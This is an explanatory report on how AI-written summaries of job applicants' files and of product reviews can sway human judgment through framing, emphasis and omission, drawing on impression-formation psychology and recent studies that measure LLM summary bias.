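# AI summaries in the judgment of applicants, authors and candidates

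## How a summary changes the judgment of a person

Recruiters, conference reviewers, caseworkers and admissions committees judge people from documents, and seldom have time to read them all. When they had a summary, a clerk or junior colleague used to write it. Now a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can write one in seconds. In this report, a digest is a short text that an AI system makes from a longer file about a person or their work, for a reader who must judge either. The file is the full source material, such as a résumé with its references, a research paper with its reviews, an interview transcript or a set of case notes.

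The assistant is the AI system that writes the digest, the evaluator is the human who reads it and judges, and the subject is the person being judged, either directly or through their work. In an interview, someone who sees a puzzled face can explain. The subject of a digest isn't present when the evaluator reads it, and usually doesn't know what it contains and has no way to correct it, so a misunderstanding that one question would clear up remains until the decision.

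LLMs sometimes invent facts, which an evaluator can catch by checking the digest against the file. A digest can also mislead when every sentence in it is true, and checking each sentence won't reveal this. It can present a fact in a better or worse light through its wording (framing), give a fact more or less weight through position, length or repetition (emphasis), or leave out a fact that the file contains (omission). Many digests include a judgment of the subject, such as "a strong candidate overall", in addition to facts from the file.

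### A worked example

In an invented example, someone applies for a post running hospital IT projects, and the file holds five facts. The applicant led a hospital's migration to a new records system, and also ran a project that the employer cancelled after an overrun. One referee wrote a strong reference, and a second wrote that the applicant needed close supervision in the first year. The employment history has an eight-month gap, which the applicant spent caring for a parent.

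Suppose the evaluator, with the whole file available, values the migration at +3, the strong reference at +2, the overrun at −2 and the supervision remark at −1. The gap should carry no weight. Combining these values into one judgment requires a rule, and the psychologist Norman Anderson spent decades testing simple algebraic ones. *Information Integration Theory* (Anderson, 2016) gives a short overview of three that he thinks hold across most of human judgment: adding, multiplying and averaging. The averaging rule suits a file best. It separates an item's value (how good or bad it is) from its weight (how much it counts), which people conflate in everyday speech.

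Judgment = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here each v is a value and each w is a weight. In *Averaging as a General Principle of Information Integration*, Singh (1979) drew the same rule from experiments on attraction, leadership and job satisfaction. The paper lists evaluating a job applicant among the everyday tasks that call for such a rule.

In this example, each of the four relevant facts has a weight of 1, the gap has a weight of 0, and the evaluator interviews everyone who scores 1 or more. The assistant writes three digests, each with one distortion and no false sentence. The first omits the overrun. The second mentions the migration at both the beginning and the end, so it counts twice. The third changes the supervision remark to "received close support in the first year", which the evaluator reads as neutral.

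| What the evaluator reads | Calculation | Judgment | Outcome at a cut-off of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full file | (3 + 2 − 2 − 1) / 4 | 0.5 | No interview |
| Digest without the overrun | (3 + 2 − 1) / 3 | 1.33 | Interview |
| Digest with the migration at double weight | (6 + 2 − 2 − 1) / 5 | 1.0 | Interview, just |
| Digest with the supervision remark made neutral | (3 + 2 − 2 + 0) / 4 | 0.75 | No interview |

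Framing seems to be the harmless change here, but only by a small margin. If the new wording is so bland that the evaluator skips it, the remark loses its weight as well as its harshness, and the score becomes 3 / 3, or 1.0. Framing and emphasis together give a score of 6 / 5, or 1.2.

By the same arithmetic, a summary can lower an applicant's score. Without the strong reference, the file averages 0. If the assistant shortens the second referee's remark to "needed close supervision" and drops "in the first year", a comment about a beginner reads as a judgment of character. Counted at −2, it lowers the score to 0.25. The caring gap is the one item in the file that is fairer to omit, because an evaluator who reads an accurate mention of it may count it at −1, which lowers the score to 0.2.

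When readers average the facts about a person, a mildly favourable fact lowers their judgment of a strong file, even though it would raise the total if they added the facts instead. For example, facts worth +3 and +2 average 2.5, and a training certificate worth +1 brings the average down to 2.0. An assistant that reports only "highlights" therefore raises the judgment even when everything it leaves out is favourable.

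These scores depend on the assumptions behind them. If the evaluator starts from a neutral presumption and counts it as one more item of value 0, the full file scores 0.4 and the digest without the overrun scores exactly 1.0, while giving the migration double weight now yields 0.83, which falls short of the cut-off. Anderson also reports that negative information tends to weigh more than positive. If the two bad facts count double, the full file scores −0.17 and omitting the overrun raises the score to 0.75, a larger increase than before but still below the cut-off. With a fixed cut-off, a small shift in score can change the decision, and the number of applicants affected depends on how many score near it. Under the original assumptions, a digest that kept all four facts at their own weight and value would score 0.5, the same as the full file.

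### The same fact in other words

Wording alone can change a rating. In the best-known demonstration, *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (1988), Levin and Gaeth asked consumers to rate ground beef on several qualities. Some saw it labelled "75% lean" and others "25% fat", which describe the same meat, and the "lean" group gave better ratings. According to Coglode, a commercial site that summarises behavioural research, 96 people took part and rated quality on a seven-point scale. An earlier experiment had found that people thought they were more likely to buy the beef under the lean label.

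Levin and Gaeth then let people taste the beef, and the effect of the label shrank. They explain this by the averaging rule: direct experience is another item with its own weight, so the label makes up a smaller share of the total. For the invented applicant, softening the supervision remark from −1 to 0 raises the judgment by 0.25 when the remark is one of four facts. In a digest that holds only the migration and the remark, the same change raises the judgment from 1.0 to 1.5, twice as much. Word choice therefore matters more in a shorter text, and its effect should shrink when an evaluator goes on to read the file, as the label's effect did when people tasted the beef.

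Framing affects only readers who care about the framed attribute. Braun, Gaeth and Levin (1997), in *Framing Effects with Differential Impact*, put chocolate in a realistic package marked either "20% fat" or "80% fat-free" and included a taste test. Only the women, for whom fat content was particularly salient, responded to the label. If a recruiter does not care about supervision in the first year, the assistant's wording of it will not affect their judgment.

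Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's disease problem of 1981 is more famous than the beef study and has been retested far more often. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reprints it. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and the reader picks one of two programmes. In one version, the first programme saves 200 people for certain, and the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the other version, 400 people die under the first programme, and the second has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. The two versions describe the same outcomes, but about 70% of people chose the certain option when they read of lives saved, and about 20% when they read of deaths. Kahneman later wrote that Tversky had got the same result from public-health officials, so training in the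 subject did not prevent the effect.

Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the disease problem as part of Many Labs, a project that tested 13 well-known effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. The effect held but was smaller, between 53% and 67% of its original size by the interval that Gaines quotes. Gaines set the problem in the COVID pandemic for 1,000 American survey respondents in 2020 and found a gap of only about 5 percentage points between the two versions, too small to distinguish from chance. He then compared his result with 11 other estimates from that year. Most were at least as large as the Many Labs figure but none matched the original, so the effect is real but smaller than textbooks report.

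Gaines also tested a version that gave both wordings, "400 will die and 200 will be saved". People chose the certain option slightly more often than they did under either wording alone, which he had not expected. This is only one survey, but it suggests that stating a fact both ways does not guarantee neutrality.

In 1998 Irwin Levin, Sandra Schneider and Gary Gaeth sorted framing effects into three types. Risky choice framing, as in the disease problem, changes people's willingness to gamble. Attribute framing, as in the beef example, changes how good a single thing seems. Goal framing changes how persuasive an appeal is, depending on whether it stresses the benefit of acting or the cost of failing to act. A summary of a person affects judgment almost entirely through attribute framing. *Double Attribute Frames* reports that judgments usually shift in the direction of the wording, so people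 like a thing better when it is described positively. Researchers have since counted how often LLM summaries change the framing of product reviews.

The wording of the evaluator's question may also affect the judgment, but the classic evidence for this has not held up. In 1993 Eldar Shafir gave people pairs of options. One was "enriched", with striking good points and striking bad ones, and the other was middling throughout. Shafir reported that people seemed to look for merits when they had to choose and for faults when they had to reject, so the enriched option could be both chosen and rejected more often than the other. The invented applicant is a clear example of an enriched option, and on Shafir's account evaluators would treat that file differently if asked "whom shall we interview?" than if asked "whom shall we drop?"

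Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, reran all eight of Shafir's scenarios and reproduced his results in only two. They tested 1,026 people, according to *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications. The atlas also lists Many Labs 2, a larger successor to the first Many Labs project, which tested one scenario and found a small effect in the opposite direction. Another paper in the atlas recovered Shafir's pattern after updating the attributes of the options. *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* (2024) draws a different theory from the same two sets of results. The current evidence is too mixed to justify designing a hiring procedure around the 1993 effect.

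### What comes first, and what colours the rest

An assistant has to put something first in a summary, and whatever comes first gets emphasis. In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Asch (1946) read 34 students a list of traits describing one person: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious. Another 24 heard the list in reverse order. The first group mostly pictured an able person with some shortcomings, while the second mostly pictured a problem case whose difficulties got in the way of real abilities. Even "impulsive" and "critical", which were in the middle both times, seemed like virtues to many in the first group and faults to many in the second.

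Asch then had a new group of 24 hear both orders, first with "envious" at the start and then with "intelligent" at the start. Fourteen said their impression changed, and ten said it did not. Some of the ten said they had waited for the end of the list before making up their minds.

People are bad at telling which parts of a description shaped their judgment. Anderson describes a 1963 experiment in which participants recalled the last adjectives of a description best, although the early ones had influenced their judgment more. If an evaluator remembers the closing line of a summary, neither the evaluator nor a researcher who interviews them can conclude from this that the line decided the judgment.

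Order effects have shrunk on retesting. Sullivan (2019), in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, compared descriptions such as "fun, witty, and vicious" with the same words reversed. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality* quotes her result as a "small primacy effect". She also tested whether the effect arises because readers assume a speaker will put the most important thing first, and found no support for this. When people judge behaviour they have watched, the effect seems to vanish. *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020) reports that judgments from later situations tracked the overall impression more closely than judgments from early ones. Someone who has watched a person in several situations has much more to weigh against the first impression than a reader of six adjectives, and reading a summary is much closer to reading the adjectives.

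Some words affect the judgment of a person more than others, wherever they appear in a description. In Asch's most cited experiment, 90 students heard of someone who was intelligent, skillful, industrious, warm, determined, practical and cautious. Another 76 heard the same list with "cold" in place of "warm". Both groups wrote a sketch of the person and then chose the word that fitted better from each of several pairs of opposites. Of those who heard "warm", 91% chose "generous" over "ungenerous". The one-word change reversed the majority view on generosity, happiness, humour and popularity. It hardly affected judgments of reliability, honesty, persistence or strength, which is evidence against a simple halo effect, in which one favourable trait improves every other judgment. The difference between "polite" (19 students) and "blunt" (26 students) had a much weaker effect.

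Asch published percentages and sample sketches with no statistical tests, which was normal in 1946. Kelley mentions an early repetition, with a different mix of sexes and regions, whose results were very close to the original. Nauts and colleagues (2014) ran a stricter test in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, which shares its title with Asch's paper. They registered their plan in advance and showed each of 1,023 people online one of seven trait lists. They scored each written description by subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive ones. The average was 3.24 for the warm person and 1.77 for the cold one, while changing "polite" to "blunt" made no difference, so this part of Asch's findings held up. Textbooks have also used his work to claim that warmth matters more than competence, though he never said so himself. The new results did not support that claim,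 since 55.3% of those who saw the warm list ranked "intelligent" as the trait that had counted most, against 19.5% for "warm".

Kelley (1950), in *The Warm-Cold Variable in First Impressions*, studied a situation closer to that of an evaluator who has read a summary. His 55 students read a short note about a man none of them knew, and then met him. According to JoVE's summary, students whose note included "cold" rated him lower on kindness, sociability and humour than those whose note included "warm". The note affected their ratings even though they had all seen the man in person.

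Reading the file after the digest may not undo the digest's effect either. Asch described an intelligent, industrious and impulsive person to 52 students, then a critical, stubborn and envious one, and then told them that the two were the same person. Thirty-two of them had difficulty forming a single impression, mostly because the two halves seemed to contradict each other. Of 24 students who heard all six traits as one person's from the start, nine reported difficulty, and only two of those mentioned contradiction. An evaluator who forms an impression from a glowing digest and then finds a cancelled project in the file is in roughly the same position as the 52 students.

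Asch and Anderson disagree about how a reader combines traits into an impression. The answer affects how far a distortion can spread. Asch held that traits change one another's meaning. He asked 38 students for synonyms of "calm" and "strong" as applied to a person who was also kind, wise and honest, and asked 41 others the same about a person who was cruel, shrewd and unscrupulous. For "strong", the first group gave words like "fearless" and "helpful", and the second gave words like "ruthless" and "overbearing". Anderson held that each trait keeps a constant value. To test this, he combined every trait in one set with every trait in another and plotted the ratings. If a trait's value is constant, "preoccupied" lowers the ratings of an earnest person and an unproductive one by the same amount, and the lines on the graph are parallel. Anderson found parallel lines, even when people had first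 written a paragraph about the person in their own words.

If Anderson is right, correcting one distorted sentence of a digest corrects its effect, but if Asch is right, a slanted opening line changes how the evaluator understands every accurate line below it. Asch looked at the synonyms people chose for a trait and Anderson at their ratings, and people can describe "calm" differently while still giving it the same number of points. Anderson's ratings are the closer evidence for a decision that comes down to a score. Many evaluators, though, write a paragraph of reasons that other people then read, and those paragraphs closely resemble Asch's synonyms. Later experiments also haven't always produced the parallel lines that Anderson's account predicts, particularly when some of the traits were unfavourable.

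### What the evaluator never reads

Readers tend to fill in what a description of a person leaves out. Asch also read the warm-cold list to 56 students without either "warm" or "cold" in it. On average, their choices fell between those of the two earlier groups, but the students were split. On the checklist, 23 of them judged the person warm, and their other choices were almost identical to those of students who had heard the word. The rest leaned towards the cold version. The checklist forced a choice, so it may have produced some of this pattern. Still, the students had inferred other traits that fit their judgment of the person's warmth. An evaluator who reads that an applicant "managed two major projects", but not how they ended, will probably assume an outcome.

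Readers also fail to lower their confidence when information is missing. *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, by Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, reports three experiments on why people who know little about a product judge it more extremely and more confidently than their information warrants. As the title suggests, the explanation is roughly that they overestimate the importance of the information they are given. The averaging rule doesn't account for missing information either. It can produce 1.33 from three facts or from thirty, and an evaluator can't tell from the number that a fourth fact existed.

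People formed impressions from other people's summaries long before LLMs. In 1987, Thomas Gilovich found that people who learn about someone second-hand judge that person more extremely than those who get the first-hand account. His explanation, as Ames and Kammrath describe it, is that tellers play down the situation and emphasise the part of the story that concerns character, which makes the impression simpler and more polarised. Tellers first leave out excuses and the lucky circumstances behind a success. For example, "needed close supervision in the first year" can easily become "needed close supervision".

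In Gilovich's pattern, second-hand accounts make good impressions better and bad ones worse. *When dirt sticks* disputes that good impressions improve. Across its three studies, people who heard about someone second-hand had worse impressions than people with first-hand information, whether the first-hand impression was good or bad. The paper proposes that tellers pass on a disproportionate amount of negative information. Both accounts concern human tellers, who have an audience to entertain. An LLM's summaries might shift impressions in the same direction, because it learned from human text, or in the opposite direction, if its training has made it polite, and the human studies cannot settle which.

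Keeping the full file one click away may not protect against omissions in a summary, because recruiters may not open it. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019) reports that people expect themselves and others to take in more information before reaching a conclusion than they in fact do, and that they stop short even when they have paid to obtain more. An employer who assumes that recruiters will open the file whenever the summary leaves a doubt makes the same mistake, since a recruiter who has already formed an opinion feels little doubt.

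### Anchors and automated advice

Anchoring is the influence of a first judgment or figure on later judgments. In the standard task, from Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman in 1995, people see a number that is plainly too high or too low and then estimate a quantity, such as the height of Mount Everest or the population of Chicago. Their estimates shift towards the number. Klein and colleagues used four such questions in Many Labs, and the effect, among the most reliable in this literature, replicated on all four. A summary can set an anchor with a score ("match: 82%") or an evaluative sentence at the top, and the evaluator adjusts from it. This can happen even if the evaluator doesn't believe the figure, as it does in the laboratory with figures that are plainly wrong.

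Over-reliance means trusting automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. An evaluator may follow wrong advice, for example by accepting "a strong candidate overall" when the evidence in the file contradicts it. An evaluator may also fail to look for things the system did not flag, for example by not checking for cancelled projects because the summary lists none.

Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked participants to judge what something was worth from estimates by sources who differed in expertise and bias. In the model that fitted the data, a source's bias shifts the value of its estimate, while its expertise mainly sets the weight. These effects multiply, so a source's bias has more influence when the source has more expertise. Participants told to think like a buyer also gave more weight to the lower estimate, while those who identified with the seller gave more to the higher one. A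 recruiter who worries mainly about making a bad hire has an outlook somewhat like the buyer's.

An evaluator skims the invented applicant's file, sees the cancelled project and arrives at 0.5, then reads the digest, which leaves out the overrun and implies 1.33. If the evaluator trusts both equally, the combined judgment is 0.92 and the applicant doesn't get an interview. If the evaluator takes the assistant for an expert and gives the digest three times the weight, the combined judgment is (0.5 + 3 × 1.33) / 4, or about 1.12, and the applicant gets an interview.

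## Product reviews: AI summaries that changed tone and choices

In the beef experiment, the researchers wrote the flattering label themselves, whereas a team at the University of California San Diego let language models choose the wording and later tested whether people who read it chose differently. The team's first paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), only counted how often a summary differed from its source. A peer reviewer then objected that nobody had shown that such differences affect decisions. The revised paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), added two newer models and a shopping experiment.

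### Counting changes of tone

The team collected 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN, and had each model summarise every text. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The framing-change fraction is the share of summaries whose label differs from that of the source:

Framing-change fraction = (summaries with a different label from their source) / (all summaries)

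The primacy score measures whether a summary draws more on the opening of its source than on the middle. The team cut each source into three equal parts and converted the parts and the summary into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A summary counts as biased if its similarity to the first third exceeds its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The final third does not affect the score.

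| Model | Changed tone, Amazon | Changed tone, interviews | Leaned on opening, Amazon | Leaned on opening, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

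Averaged over all six models and both kinds of text, 26.42% of summaries changed tone and 10.12% leaned on the opening. The first paper reported 21.86% and 5.94%, and the whole increase comes from Qwen3 and Gemma 3, the two models from 2025. Their summaries were also closer in meaning to every part of the source than the older models' summaries, so they seem to have covered more and still changed the tone more often. Both models are much smaller than the assistants that employers can use in late 2026, so we can infer little about those assistants from their rates. The rates are still evidence against the idea that the problem was already fading as models improved.

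GPT-4o-mini's labels contain errors. Alessa and colleagues checked it by having it guess the star ratings of 500 Amazon reviews, and its guess fell in the right class 92% of the time. If it mislabels 8% of sources and 8% of summaries, and these mistakes are unrelated, the two labels would disagree in up to about 15% of pairs even if no summary had changed the tone. That is roughly the disagreement rate for GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Llama models on Amazon reviews. Labelling mistakes probably cause less disagreement than this, because when GPT-4o-mini mislabels a review, it is likely to mislabel the summary in the same way. Rates above 40% are harder to explain by labelling mistakes, although the check did not cover interviews.

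Using a single label for each text also causes problems when the text is mixed. One customer praised a Samsung tablet's apps and wallpaper, complained about its storage, connection and battery, and ended by saying they were returning it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary covered the praise in half a sentence, devoted the rest to the faults, and mentioned the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so Alessa and colleagues count this pair as a change of framing, even though the summary conveys the customer's verdict.

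The primacy score met a similar objection. The team argued that all parts of an interview are equally valid, so a summary shouldn't favour any of them. The paper's area chair, the senior academic who weighed its reviews, replied that summarising would then be pointless. A customer may well put the verdict first, and then a good summary should draw more on the opening. The score also depends on the 0.05 threshold, which the team chose as a rule of thumb. Their statistical tests confirmed that summaries were, on average, closer to the beginning than to the middle for every model tested, but the difference was small. For GPT-3.5-turbo on Amazon reviews, the averages were 0.848 for the beginning and 0.826 for the middle.

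The Amazon sample was also unusual. To bring out any primacy effect, the team used the 1,000 longest reviews that would fit into the models' memory. These averaged about 2,180 tokens (words or pieces of words), longer than the reviews most shoppers read and closer to the length of a file about a person.

### Which way the tone moved

The framing-change fraction includes both summaries that flatter a product and summaries that disparage it. For the four older models, Alessa and colleagues also broke the changes down by direction. Their figures for Amazon reviews are below, with the rarer shifts grouped together.

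| Model | Positive to neutral | Negative to neutral | Neutral or negative to positive | Neutral or positive to negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.4% | 3.9% | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.2% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 21.2% | 6.9% | 3.8% | 2.6% |

With every model, the most common change was from a positive review to a neutral summary. This may be partly because the sample had more positive reviews than negative ones, so more reviews could become less positive. Between two-thirds and four-fifths of all changes were to neutral, so these models mostly toned down strong opinions. In the interviews, the main changes were from negative to neutral (8.9% to 13.1% of summaries) and from neutral to negative (7.3% to 8.6%), which roughly offset each other.

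About 4% of the Amazon summaries from each of the older models leaned positive, smoothing out complaints and amplifying praise. Press accounts such as ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* gave the impression that the models generally do this.

Summaries that merge many reviews may behave differently from summaries of a single review. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) attributes a positivity bias to AI summaries of consumer reviews. A model that summarizes what many customers have in common can omit a complaint that only a few made, whereas a summary of one long review has no majority view to draw on. A personnel file with several referees shares features of both cases.

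### What shoppers did with the altered summaries

Alessa and colleagues recruited 70 people and showed them either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or a model's summaries of those reviews. According to ScienceBlog, the participants came from Prolific, an online panel, and chose between two manufacturers of the same kind of product without knowing which review a model had made more positive. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time after reading the summary and 52.3% after reading the original. The team also found that readers of the summaries would pay 4.5% more for the same product.

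The paper's abstract describes this as people being "32% more likely" to purchase, but the gap is about 31 percentage points, a relative increase of 60%. The chi-squared test (χ² = 78, p < 0.001) seems to treat each choice as independent, although the 70 people must have made several choices each to produce a value that high. Choices by the same person tend to be similar, so the test overstates the certainty, but a gap this large would very likely remain significant in a test that accounts for this.

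UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* tested pairs of reviews and summaries chosen for their extreme changes of framing. In every pair, the original was neutral or negative and the summary was positive. The experiment therefore estimates the effect of a summary that gets the tone badly wrong in the product's favour, not the effect of an average summary. For the older models, a shift of that kind occurred in about 4% of Amazon summaries. If each of these raised purchases by 31 points and no other summary had any effect, purchases across the whole sample would rise by about 1.3 points.

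Even that figure leaves out the summaries that made a product sound worse, because nobody in the experiment read them. Their effect might not cancel out that of the summaries that made a product sound better. Lior (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, reworded statements from Amazon reviews to sound more positive or more negative and found that the positive versions influenced readers more.

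The two texts also differed in more than tone. A summary is shorter and tidier than a rambling review, and either quality could make a product more attractive. A third group, reading summaries that kept the original tone, would separate the effect of tone from those of length and tidiness. Omission alone can also change the tone. In ScienceBlog's example, the summary of a lukewarm headlamp review leaves out the stiff headband, the awkward charging port and the two stars the customer deducted.

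The gap was probably so large because participants, unlike Levin and Gaeth's tasters, had only the text to judge by and no reason to distrust it.

### Attempts to correct the summaries

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies, some for tone and emphasis and some for false statements, and none worked in every case. The simplest was to tell the model to be an unbiased summariser, cover the whole text and preserve its sentiment. With Llama-3-8B on Amazon reviews, the share of summaries that changed tone rose from 14.5% to 15.2%, and the share that relied on the opening rose from 7.0% to 22.9%. On interviews, the same instruction lowered changes of tone from 21.9% to 21.0%. Newer models follow instructions far better, so a similar prompt may work better today, but an employer would have to measure that.

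Another method summarised the beginning, middle and end separately, gave each about a third of the available length and joined the results. This improved coverage, raising average similarity to the three parts of the source from 0.843 to 0.910, but the primacy score doubled to 15.1%. The increase may reflect a flaw in the score more than in the method, because a closer match to every part leaves more room for a gap of 0.05 between two of them. Shuffling the source's sentences before summarising also improved coverage, but it raised changes of tone to 21.2%, presumably because a review's "but" and "still" lose their meaning out of order.

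Making negative words less likely as the model wrote gave the best result for tone on Amazon reviews. It cut tone changes from 14.5% to 13.6% of summaries, while the primacy score rose to 18.4%. In a summary of a person, this method would itself be a distortion. A summary of a reference that mentions close supervision needs words for it, yet making those words less likely will still lower the count of tone changes if the model's summaries are usually too harsh.

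Other remedies targeted hallucination, the invention of facts. The team measured it by asking models whether news stories from after their training were true, and the models failed on about 60% of the questions. Live Science wrongly applied this figure to questions about the product reviews, which the team did not test. Asking models to state their confidence with each answer helped the smaller ones. Phi-3-mini correctly sorted a true story and its falsified version in 29% of pairs with this method, up from 8%. Llama-3-8B, the largest model in that test, fell from 21% to 19%.

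### Human writers, and readers with more to go on

One peer reviewer pointed out that the team had no human summaries for comparison, so a rate of 26% might be better or worse than a person's. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) fill part of that gap in *Frame In, Frame Out*, which compares 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles by 27 systems with summaries written by people. They call a summary framed if it pushes one interpretation of the event through loaded wording, selective emphasis, omission or blame. For example, one human summary reported a study's finding that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages, while a system wrote of "a growing scandal" over meat products.

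Three language models voted on whether each summary was framed. As a check, an expert in linguistics labelled 320 of the summaries, with a second expert for doubtful cases. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the votes for "framed", but also judged 16.3% of the summaries voted unframed to be framed. Pastorino and Moosavi therefore count each summary voted framed as 0.778 and each summary voted unframed as 0.163. If half of a system's summaries were voted framed, its rate is 0.47.

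On this measure, people framed about 53% of their summaries of political news and 31% of those on health and science. Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often exceeded both figures, while older and smaller systems tended to fall below them, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation. Extra training on human-written BBC summaries lowered a model's rate by 8 to 19 percentage points. The human rates matter as much as the models' because a clerk who summarises a file slants it too. No neutral text exists, so the fair comparison for an AI summary is the clerk's version. The experts checked only summaries by models, so the correction may fit the human ones less well. The rate of framing also doesn't show whom the framing favours.

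Outside the laboratory, people often read AI summaries alongside other information. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results pages on four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary. Others had one at the top or in the middle of the page that stressed either the benefits or the harms. Compared with people who saw no summary, readers of the benefit summary had attitudes about 0.25 standard deviations more favourable, and readers of the harm summary about 0.27 less favourable.

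Those two groups differed by about half a standard deviation, and this comparison is the closest parallel to two digests that select different facts from one file. If one reader of each version is picked at random, the reader of the benefit version has the more favourable attitude about 64% of the time. The effect is clear, though far smaller than the shoppers' 31 points. The summaries had smaller effects on what people intended to do and which policies they supported, and the benefit version alone had no reliable effect on either. Placing the summary at the top slightly strengthened the effect on attitudes, but not the other effects.

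People who trusted AI more tended to move further towards the summary's view. Those who knew little about the topic were also easier to sway, at least with the benefit version. An evaluator reading about a subject for the first time is in the same position.

Readers do not always respond to a slant. In August 2025, the University of Delaware Sensify Lab gave 225 people news articles that AI had rewritten with a different sentiment and framing. The changes had little effect on how readers perceived the articles, except that extreme sentiment made an article seem more biased. With 45 people in each group, the experiment could detect only medium or larger effects, so it might have missed a shift like the one Xu and colleagues measured. The exception still suggests that obviously slanted wording makes readers warier than mild wording does.

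Labeling the text as AI-written might have a similar effect, but a business has reasons to avoid doing so. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* compares balanced and positive-only review summaries, with and without an AI label. The study was motivated by concern that labels have unintended economic costs for shopping platforms.

### From products to people

Alessa told Live Science that shifts of framing could affect how readers perceive a person when a model summarises students' profiles for school admissions. Her experiment doesn't test this. Its participants made imaginary purchases, with no criteria to apply and nobody to answer to. A recruiter may have a scoring sheet and a manager who asks for reasons. These could reduce the influence of tone, or the recruiter could simply use the summary's phrases to fill in the sheet and give the reasons. The effect should still depend on what other evidence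 the evaluator sees. An evaluator who reads only the summary is in the same position as the shoppers, while one who also has the file open is closer to the people looking at a page of search results.

The measures apply less well to personnel files than the effect does. A product review is an opinion, so its tone is most of its content, whereas much of a personnel file consists of dates, posts and results. In the invented application from the hospital IT manager, cutting "in the first year" from the remark about supervision would probably not change the digest's overall label, so a count of tone changes would miss the cut. An employer who wants to find such changes has to compare the digest with the file fact by fact.

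Selection also differs from shopping because applicants compete. If every digest made its subject sound better by the same amount, the applicants' order would stay the same, and more of them would get through only if there were a fixed cut-off. Flattening, which made up most of the changes in the Amazon reviews, alters the order. Suppose a model makes the strong reference in the invented file bland, so that its value falls from +2 to 0 and the applicant's score from 0.5 to 0. A rival whose poor reference is made equally bland gains. One bad summary can do little harm to a product with hundreds of reviews and thousands of buyers, but an applicant usually has one file and one digest for each job.

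## Résumé summaries written under different names

An assistant that summarises a job application usually reads the applicant's name together with the work history. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an American experiment with more than 83,000 applications in which distinctively Black names lowered the rate of employer follow-up by 2.1 percentage points. If an LLM has a similar tendency, its summary could pass the effect on to an evaluator who never sees the name. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by having four LLMs write nearly a million summaries in which only the applicant's name changed.

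### One résumé, eight names

Nghiem and colleagues built 1,073 résumés with career histories modelled on real ones. For each job, they added four task descriptions copied word for word from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They made five versions of most résumés by varying the tasks, for a total of 5,118 versions, and paired each version with three real job advertisements.

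Each version then got eight names, one for every combination of two genders and four groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian). The first names came from a pool of 320 that strongly signal one group. The surname was always Schwartz for White applicants, Washington for Black, Vazquez for Hispanic and Yang for Asian. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B) each summarized every named version twice, producing 5,118 × 3 × 8 × 4 × 2, or 982,656, summaries.

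The prompt required exactly four sentences. The first three could report only facts from the résumé, and the last, the evaluative sentence, had to explain how the applicant's experience fitted the job. The models had to write "the applicant" and "they" throughout. In the results, 99.6% of digests left out the first name, and none contained a surname or a gendered pronoun. Readers therefore almost never see the name, so any effect it has on them must come through the wording.

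The prompt is about how the experience fits the job, not whether it does, so the evaluative sentence is closer to a recommendation than a verdict. The résumés also list only duties, with no cancelled projects, lukewarm references or gaps that an assistant could soften or omit. This design therefore leaves much less room for framing than a file like the invented hospital manager's.

### Separating the name from chance

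An LLM can produce different outputs from the same input, even when it is set to always pick the most likely next word, because tiny numerical differences in the computation can change which word ranks first when two are nearly tied. A difference between the summaries for Yang and Schwartz may therefore not be due to the name. The second run under each name measures how much the wording varies by chance, and only variation beyond that counts as an effect of the name.

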